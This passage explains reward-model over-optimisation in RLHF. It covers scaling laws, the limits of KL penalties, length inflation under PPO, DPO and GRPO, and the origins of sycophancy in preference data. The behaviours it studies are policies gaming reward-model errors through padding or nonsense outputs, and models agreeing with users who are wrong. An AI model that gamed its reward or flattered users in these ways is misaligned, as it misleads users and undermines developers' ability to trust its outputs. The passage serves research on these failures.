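The fitted coefficients a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to optimisation strength. The square root is natural because, if rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the ideal policy at K nats raises the average reward by σ√(2K). Under the first formula, best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which that gain peaks, while reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times under the second. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed it up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

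One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", put to a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and a proxy with 12 million.

| N | Best response according to the proxy | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with a "spinning jet" that stirs up debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

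The proxy scored the tornado above the correct answer, and the gold model scored it below. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture this second kind of error, where the gold model's scores differ from what people want.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the reward model extrapolating badly. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise, but the gold score still rises.

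Larger proxies withstood optimisation better, as did proxies trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If the coefficients stay constant, splitting the same distance into k rounds and retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons in each would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score.

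These were small models by today's standards, but later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. The problem therefore occurs even without an explicit reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove it and may have made it worse.

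Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data allows more movement, but with steeply diminishing returns: doubling the gain requires about M⁴ comparisons in place of M.

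Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the best gold score. But for the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost equally well (with best-of-N, 99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact form remains uncertain. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and trained no policy, so this was a test of ideal optimisation.

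Much current training uses generative reward models, which are language models that write out their judgements. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that the best gold score rises with the size of both the policy and the reward model. The paper fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations and explicitly doesn't claim a universal law.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

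A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argues for improving the reward instead. Gao and colleagues' results support this view. When they added a KL penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

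*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that the KL penalty can fail even when the policy stays very close to the reference model. The proof applies when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000. A policy that writes such nonsense once in a thousand responses gains about 10 units of average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, even though its other 999 responses are no better than before.

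In general, they show that heavy-tailed errors allow a policy to reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with true quality no higher than the reference model's. The formula for the ideal policy is also undefined in this case, because Z is infinite for every positive β. If the errors are instead light-tailed (normally distributed, for example) and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

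Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This makes the extreme failure unlikely for these two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

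Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality. In their example, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses correctly, but its scores for responses within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet selecting for extremely high scores picks almost only responses from that middle band, with large errors. However strict the selection becomes, the average quality of these responses can't rise more than one standard deviation above the mean.

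The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. They also note that bounding the reward prevents the failure, but a bound can distort the goal where extreme outcomes matter, such as large losses in share trading.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to exponentiate. With one fixed target response per prompt, the loss is −ln π(target), and Dierking and colleagues note that its ideal minimiser gives the target a probability of one. This holds whether the target was much better than the alternatives or only slightly better, since the loss contains no information about how they compare.

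Training a model to imitate demonstrations does not necessarily enlarge a bias across prompts. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations in a dataset open with praise, and nothing in the prompts indicates which ones. A model that can't memorise the individual examples minimises its loss by opening with praise 60% of the time. Optimising a reward that favours praise can instead push the rate towards 100%. Imitation still changes the model a lot when the demonstrations differ sharply from the reference model's outputs.

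DPO has the same ideal policy as RLHF, but its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change relative to each other. Training can therefore lower the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The figures below are invented and use β = 1.

| | Probability of chosen response | Probability of rejected response | DPO loss |
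|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Policy that raises the chosen response | 20% | 8% | 0.34 |
| Policy that lowers both | 5% | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The last policy has by far the lowest loss, although it has halved the probability of the response people preferred, an effect called likelihood displacement. Nearly 15 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair, and nobody has judged those responses.

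Raheja and Pochhi trace it to the limits of offline data, a fixed set of responses collected before training. They also report a theoretical result that offline methods need data covering the responses of every possible policy to be sure of finding the best one, while reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses needs data covering only the best policy's responses. During reinforcement learning, an unwanted new response can receive a low score once the policy starts to produce it, but DPO on a fixed dataset has no such correction.

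### Where real training departs from the ideal

No one computes the ideal policy for a large language model, because that would mean scoring every possible response. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that PPO only approximates this policy, by sampling some responses and making many small updates. A high-scoring response that is never sampled gets no direct reinforcement, even if the ideal policy would give it most of the probability.

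Training also produces a less extreme shift than the ideal. Most of Wang and colleagues' runs used a penalty weight equivalent to β = 200. At that strength, a reward gap of 0.05 would multiply the odds of a trait by about 22,000. But after 200 steps, their policies had moved along the covariance as if β were between 41 and 49.

More training did not close the gap. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues raised the reward for formatting and trained for 400 steps at three penalty weights. Under their first-order theory, doubling β should double the final change.

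| β | Extra formatting elements at which the response levelled off |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 7.4 |

The early speed of the change hardly depended on β. Wang and colleagues suggest that training contains a hidden restraint in addition to the explicit penalty, but this explanation failed in a later test where they lowered the reward for formatting. PPO may provide such a restraint, because it limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. Gao and colleagues say that this slows the growth of the KL divergence from the initial policy even without an explicit penalty.

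Some developers also replace the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(β × r) again, so three ideal rounds at β = 1 would raise the share of praise from 30% to 90%, as would one round at β = 3. In the paper's experiments, resets gave better results than a weaker penalty from the start. The paper attributes their advantage over a gradually weakened penalty to resets keeping the policy near responses on which the reward model had proved reliable.

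The covariance changes as the policy's responses change, so a forecast made at the start of training can become inaccurate. Wang and colleagues also used the covariance to rank their six edited reward models by how much each would widen the gap between the original proxy's score and that of stronger judges. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed orders was 0.94 between steps 20 and 30, but it fell to −0.77 by steps 160 to 200, when the order had largely reversed. When they replaced the proxy rather than editing it, using one of three reward models trained on more data or built on a different base model, the predicted order held for all 200 steps. These tests all used one small policy and one main family of reward models. Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing the covariance during training, particularly after an edit that lowers the reward for something the policy already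 does often.

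## Why do responses get longer?

Response length is the clearest documented case of RLHF amplifying a small bias. Labellers choose the longer of two responses in slightly more than half of comparisons, and reward models turn this into a much stronger preference. Some training objectives also depend on length, regardless of what the labellers preferred.

### How much of the reward comes from length

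Early RLHF papers noted that responses got longer but mostly treated this as an artefact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement longer responses explained. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the better of two answers to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, and which one counted as better depended on the instructions the model was given for each.

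| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
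| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the starting model, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

"A Long Way to Go" separated length from other improvements by sorting responses into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all the gain came from responses getting longer. The within-band figure is less certain because few bands contained responses from both before and after training. Tripling the KL penalty kept responses shorter, but still only 15% of the reward gain was not due to length. That share is higher on Stack, partly because its starting responses were already close to the length limit.

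Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a response of 78 tokens scores 0.5 whatever it contains. PPO with this reward beat the starting model about as often as PPO with the learned reward did. The judges were language models standing in for human raters, and they may favour long responses, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight WebGPT samples from the starting model gave longer responses than training on the length formula (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty when training on the formula also made responses longer and lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy learns to reach the target length by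 writing more descriptive answers.

"A Long Way to Go" tested four ways to limit length during PPO: a heavier KL penalty, a penalty on length, rescaled rewards, and leaving long responses out of the updates. None worked in all three settings. Responses still ended up longer than before training, and rewards were lower than with standard PPO. The length penalty raised the reward only on RLCD, and leaving out long responses raised it only on WebGPT.

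Changing the reward model's training data had larger effects, but these varied by dataset. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, this cut the average response to 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and the judges preferred the new model to the standard PPO model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

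### From labels to reward models

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly mild imbalance in human preference data from Anthropic, where labellers chose the longer response in 58% of test pairs. Some of this imbalance follows from the labellers' instructions. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers ask labellers to choose the more informative response, which tends to be longer.

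Whether PPO lengthens responses also depends on what the reward model is trained to judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness, longer responses tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen responses. They think this is because a short response, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

Reward models exaggerate the imbalance toward longer responses in the labels. If rewards and lengths followed a joint normal distribution, WebGPT's correlation of 0.72 between them would mean the longer of two responses scored higher about 76% of the time. In the labels, the longer response won only 55.7% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of responses, but the gap is large.

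To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. It learned little about most pairs. Where it became confident, it usually favoured the longer response, including in most of the pairs it got wrong. Length is easy to detect and somewhat informative, so a model that can't detect subtler signs of quality relies on it. Strong optimisation can then amplify this preference, as the reweighting formula predicts.

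Zhao and colleagues fitted a small network to the relationship between length and reward, and found that reward rose steeply with length among short responses, flattened among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token will therefore correct too little for short responses and too much for long ones.

Formatting is a related bias, but fewer studies have measured it directly. Zhao and colleagues list a preference for numbered lists and tables among the known faults of reward models. In Wang and colleagues' forecasting experiment, changing the reward for headings, bold text and lists also changed response length. Li and colleagues treat length, format and sycophancy as separate biases and train a reward model to keep as little information as possible about whichever one the developer names.

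Reward models also respond to subtler features of style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared five reward models' scores with how typical each text was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4. A reward model with no length bias could therefore still favour one model's way of writing.

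### Objectives that depend on length

The log-probabilities in the DPO loss are sums over tokens, so the same small change per token counts for more in a longer response. Suppose training makes every token in both responses 1% more probable. The policy has not learned to tell good text from bad, but at β = 1 the DPO loss still changes:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Loss before | Loss after |
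|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 100 tokens | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 200 tokens | 200 tokens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.69 | 2.12 |

If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer, DPO's sum over tokens adds to the advantage that longer responses already have. In Singhal and colleagues' three settings, DPO raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens, from 203 to 248 and from 59 to 68. Those datasets all favoured longer responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the sum. Zhao and colleagues describe several fixes, including SimPO, which normalises for length, and SamPO, which normalises per token.

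Training with verifiable rewards can change response length even though no labeller is involved. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this effect to GRPO, which averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token one. Training therefore reinforces short correct responses more per token than long correct ones, and penalises long wrong responses less per token than short wrong ones. A model that is mostly right should drift towards shorter responses, and one that is mostly wrong towards longer ones.

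Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, averages in the same way but pushes the model towards shorter responses. Both methods skip updates that would move the policy too far, but GSPO skips whole responses while GRPO skips single tokens. With a common setting, GSPO skips more incorrect responses than correct ones. The correct responses then dominate the update, and the averaging favours the shorter ones among them.

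Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. But responses also grew under GSPO when the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the training data. Their own method multiplies each response's GSPO loss by the response's length, which cancels the averaging. It raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average response length from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and its score on the 2025 AIME from 59.2 to 76.3.

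### Useful detail and padding

The AIME result supports a common defence of longer responses, that they can do more. People often want an explanation as well as an answer, and in those cases a reward model should reward detail. One WebGPT example shows why it is hard to separate useful detail from unnecessary length. Asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but then discussed glass, cups, salt and sand at length. The first sentence was an improvement, but most of the rest was not needed to answer the question.

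Conversation benchmarks have the same difficulty because they often use a language model as the judge, and such judges tend to favour long responses. AlpacaEval, which has GPT-4 compare two models' responses, therefore offers a length-controlled win rate. To calculate it, a statistical model estimates how much the difference in length affects GPT-4's choices, then predicts the win rate for responses of equal length. Zhao and colleagues consider this a more accurate measure of quality than the raw win rate.

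The length adjustment makes it harder to raise a score by padding, but it is based on how long the extra text is, not on what the text contributes. If a model wins because it includes a necessary step, the adjustment may remove some of the credit for that step. Other traits can still sway the judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that a length-controlled score doesn't show whether the policy has become more confident or more sycophantic.

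Stronger evidence comes from varying length and content separately. Fein and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems, where a solution can become longer without becoming less correct. For open-ended questions, an editor could cut a response to half its length while keeping every relevant fact, and readers could choose between the two versions without knowing which was the original. The cut text was padding if readers preferred the short version, and useful if they preferred the long one or did better with it on a task such as following instructions. Developers can also train two models with the same reward but different pressure on length, and check whether the one that writes less solves fewer problems.

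### Shorter responses without lower scores

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ran a comparison of this last kind. They trained two Qwen3 models on conversational prompts with GRPO and a learned reward model, with and without a correction for length. The correction multiplies the reward R by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer:

corrected reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length)

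The average covers this response and the model's other responses to the same prompt, and α was 0.33. Li and colleagues chose multiplication because subtracting a penalty for each token lets the policy easily gain reward by writing less, however bad the response. With a subtracted penalty of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, cutting any response from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 raises its reward by 0.2. Under the multiplied version, if the average length is 1,000 tokens, the same cut adds 0.13 when R is 0.9 but only 0.015 when R is 0.1.

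The table gives each model's benchmark score, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
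| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's responses on Arena-Hard-Auto, but the corrected version produced a slightly higher score with responses of almost the original length, so the gain in score did not require longer responses. The choice of benchmark also matters, since ordinary GRPO raised the smaller model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto but lowered it on AlpacaEval.

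Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. A model trained with their corrected method scored 60.1 on the 2024 AIME with 7,923 tokens per response, while one trained with GRPO scored 57.1 with 11,079. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result, because responses may be too short under GSPO and much longer than necessary under GRPO.

### Reward models that penalise length

Some developers have removed length bias from the reward model's training data, and several of the resulting models now have the opposite bias. For each problem in their mathematics test, Fein and colleagues produced a short correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. An older reward model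 preferred the correct solution far more often when it was padded. Padding made several newer models, including some near the top of a leading benchmark, more likely to prefer the short wrong solution. A language model wrote the padding, so the newer models may also have been reacting to clumsy rewriting.

A reward model can penalise length on one kind of prompt and encourage it on another. Li and colleagues used a Skywork reward model when GRPO doubled the length of their responses. Fein and colleagues describe that reward model as overcorrected for length bias, yet its scores still rose with length on a broad benchmark (correlation 0.27).

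Fein and colleagues correct for length bias by editing the reward model's internal activations. They average these activations separately for padded and short solutions, take the difference as a direction that represents length, and remove that direction before the model computes its score. On the broad benchmark, this cut the correlation between the older model's scores and response length from 0.61 to 0.07. When each of the five reward models picked the best of 64 responses, average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

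### Does correcting one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy that can no longer gain reward through length will gain it through other traits that the reward model scores highly. They call this reward bias substitution. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and the same Skywork reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

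| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it states higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and neither did the rate at which the model gave in to users who disagreed with it. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the repair a success.

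The cause of the extra confidence is less clear. Reward models score hedged answers lower, as substitution would require. But hedging also takes up tokens, so a length penalty could remove it even if confidence did not affect the reward model's score. Training with the penalty and no reward model would help separate these explanations. The fall in accuracy could also come from the type of penalty. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount per token, the method Li and colleagues criticise. At λ = 8, cutting 50 tokens raises the reward by four points whatever those tokens contain. Li and colleagues' rescaling avoids this problem, but they did not report confidence or factual accuracy for their conversational models, so their results can't rule out substitution either.

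Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length by pooling responses to many prompts. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models ended up penalising length, and in three of them the penalty was stronger than the original bias, whether that bias had been for or against length. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points. This is good evidence that a correction can succeed on the measure it targets and still fail in use, but the researchers did not measure other traits here, so the failures could simply be overcorrection.

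They also examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Controlling for model and prompt, responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although in the GRPO experiment it did not significantly change how often the model gave in.

The mathematics supports the broader claim better than the experiments do. A trait grows or shrinks with its covariance with the exponentiated reward, so changing the reward for length will usually shift other traits that vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of those responses is known. The outcome also depends on which responses the policy produces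 after training.

They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising against the repaired reward from at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. Even then, developers can rule out substitution only among the traits they measure.

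## Why do models agree with users who are wrong?

Users are often right, so labellers have good reason to choose agreeable responses in many comparisons. A reward model can learn from those choices to favour agreement in general, much as it learns to favour length. The language model's agreement becomes sycophancy when the user is mistaken or has behaved badly.

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways. Some put a false claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and check whether the model adopts it. Others object after the model answers correctly ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") and check whether it gives up its answer. To test for social sycophancy, researchers give the model a user's account of a quarrel or a decision and check whether it approves of conduct that other people would criticise. A model can do badly on one test and well on another, which explains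 part of the disagreement over where sycophancy comes from.

### The founding studies

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested whether models agree with a user's opinions. In each prompt, an invented user gives a short biography, states a view and asks the model to choose between two answers. For example, Alice says she is a language researcher who disagrees with the claim that most work on text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees with the claim. The prompts covered contested questions in politics, philosophy and language research. A model that ignored the biographies should match the user's view about half the time, but larger models matched it far more often. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and even models with no RLHF agreed with the user. Perez and colleagues suggested that base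 models learn this from web text, where people often talk to others who share their views.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on tasks closer to ordinary use. When users asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most. The researchers also asked for analyses of 15 famous poems while naming the wrong poet. Every assistant could attribute these poems correctly, but they often repeated the user's error without correcting it.

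All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, so these results show that sycophancy was common among such models but not that the feedback caused it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also examined the feedback.

### What labellers prefer

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the labeller's choice. It predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also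 made a response more likely to be chosen.

The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote responses that either agreed with the user or corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This was a demanding test because the agreeing responses were the most persuasive of 4,096 samples and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

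A newer audit finds a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how much each response in three datasets agreed with the user, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

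| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 58% that Zhao and colleagues found for longer responses. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was stronger for valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, than for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that labellers don't have a general preference for flattery, but that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still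 learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong.

Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. These voters are members of the public judging responses in their own conversations, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also differ in their prompts and the models that wrote the responses, so the audit can't show which difference matters.

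Raters' working conditions could add a further bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress may change which responses raters choose. Suppose rested raters choose the more soothing of two responses 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 60% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the soothing response wins 55% of comparisons, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't change that. Measuring agreement between raters may not reveal the bias either, because people working under the same conditions may share it. The paper offers predictions and a plan for testing them, but no evidence yet that the effect occurs in preference data.

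### From a labeller's bias to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a preference like this makes a model more sycophantic. They consider only prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and define a policy's sycophancy as the average probability that its response to such a prompt endorses the user's position. A wrong answer to a neutral question doesn't count, because there is no user belief to endorse.

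Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour agreement over correction. For these mixed pairs, they define the labellers' bias on a prompt as

B = average of ln( P(agreeing response preferred) / P(correcting response preferred) )

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the average reward for agreeing responses minus the average reward for correcting ones. If labellers prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in every pair that contains one of each, this gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The covariance theorem implies that, under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

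Agreement can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons, but the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins, so the gap B is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection, and had a language model write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each question. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer. The researchers warn that the two sets of responses were written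 under different instructions and may differ in tone, so part of the gap could come from higher rewards for an encouraging style.

As the gaps predicted, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned model it started from. But most prompts had a negative gap, so a reward model of this kind can reduce sycophancy on many questions while increasing it on others.

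Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer a response that agrees with it. The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits this idea but doesn't establish it. A direct test would be to show the same pairs of responses to the users who wrote the prompts and to independent labellers.

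### Does RLHF create sycophancy?

Perez and colleagues' result for models with no RLHF suggests that sycophancy can begin in pretraining. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist disputed this in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), after giving OpenAI's base models the same test about language research. The largest GPT-3 base model, davinci, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and the newer davinci-002 did so 53.5% of the time, both barely above chance. Larger base models did not agree more often, but two of OpenAI's later post-trained models were clearly sycophantic.

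Replies to the post ruled out some explanations. Ethan Perez asked whether the two analyses had used different statistics, since his team had counted how often the agreeing answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Recalculating barely changed the results. Another reader noticed that nostalgebraist's prompts lacked the words "I believe the best answer is", which Anthropic had placed before the model's choice. Adding them moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. A third suggested that Anthropic's starting model had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, but Perez had said it had not. The remaining difference may come from the pretraining data, since a base model imitates many kinds of conversation and some contain more agreement than others.

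Part of the wider dispute comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that this depends on how firmly the model held the answer as well as on how much the user's claim moved it. They measure the two separately on multiple-choice questions:

gap = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

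push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

In this invented example, the same suggestion has a push of 1 on both models.

| | Probability of own answer | Probability of suggested answer | Gap before | Gap after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | −0.31 | Changes its answer |
| Post-trained model | 96% | 2% | 3.87 | 2.87 | Keeps its answer |

The post-trained model looks more resistant, but the suggestion shifted its log-odds by exactly as much. It simply started with a larger lead.

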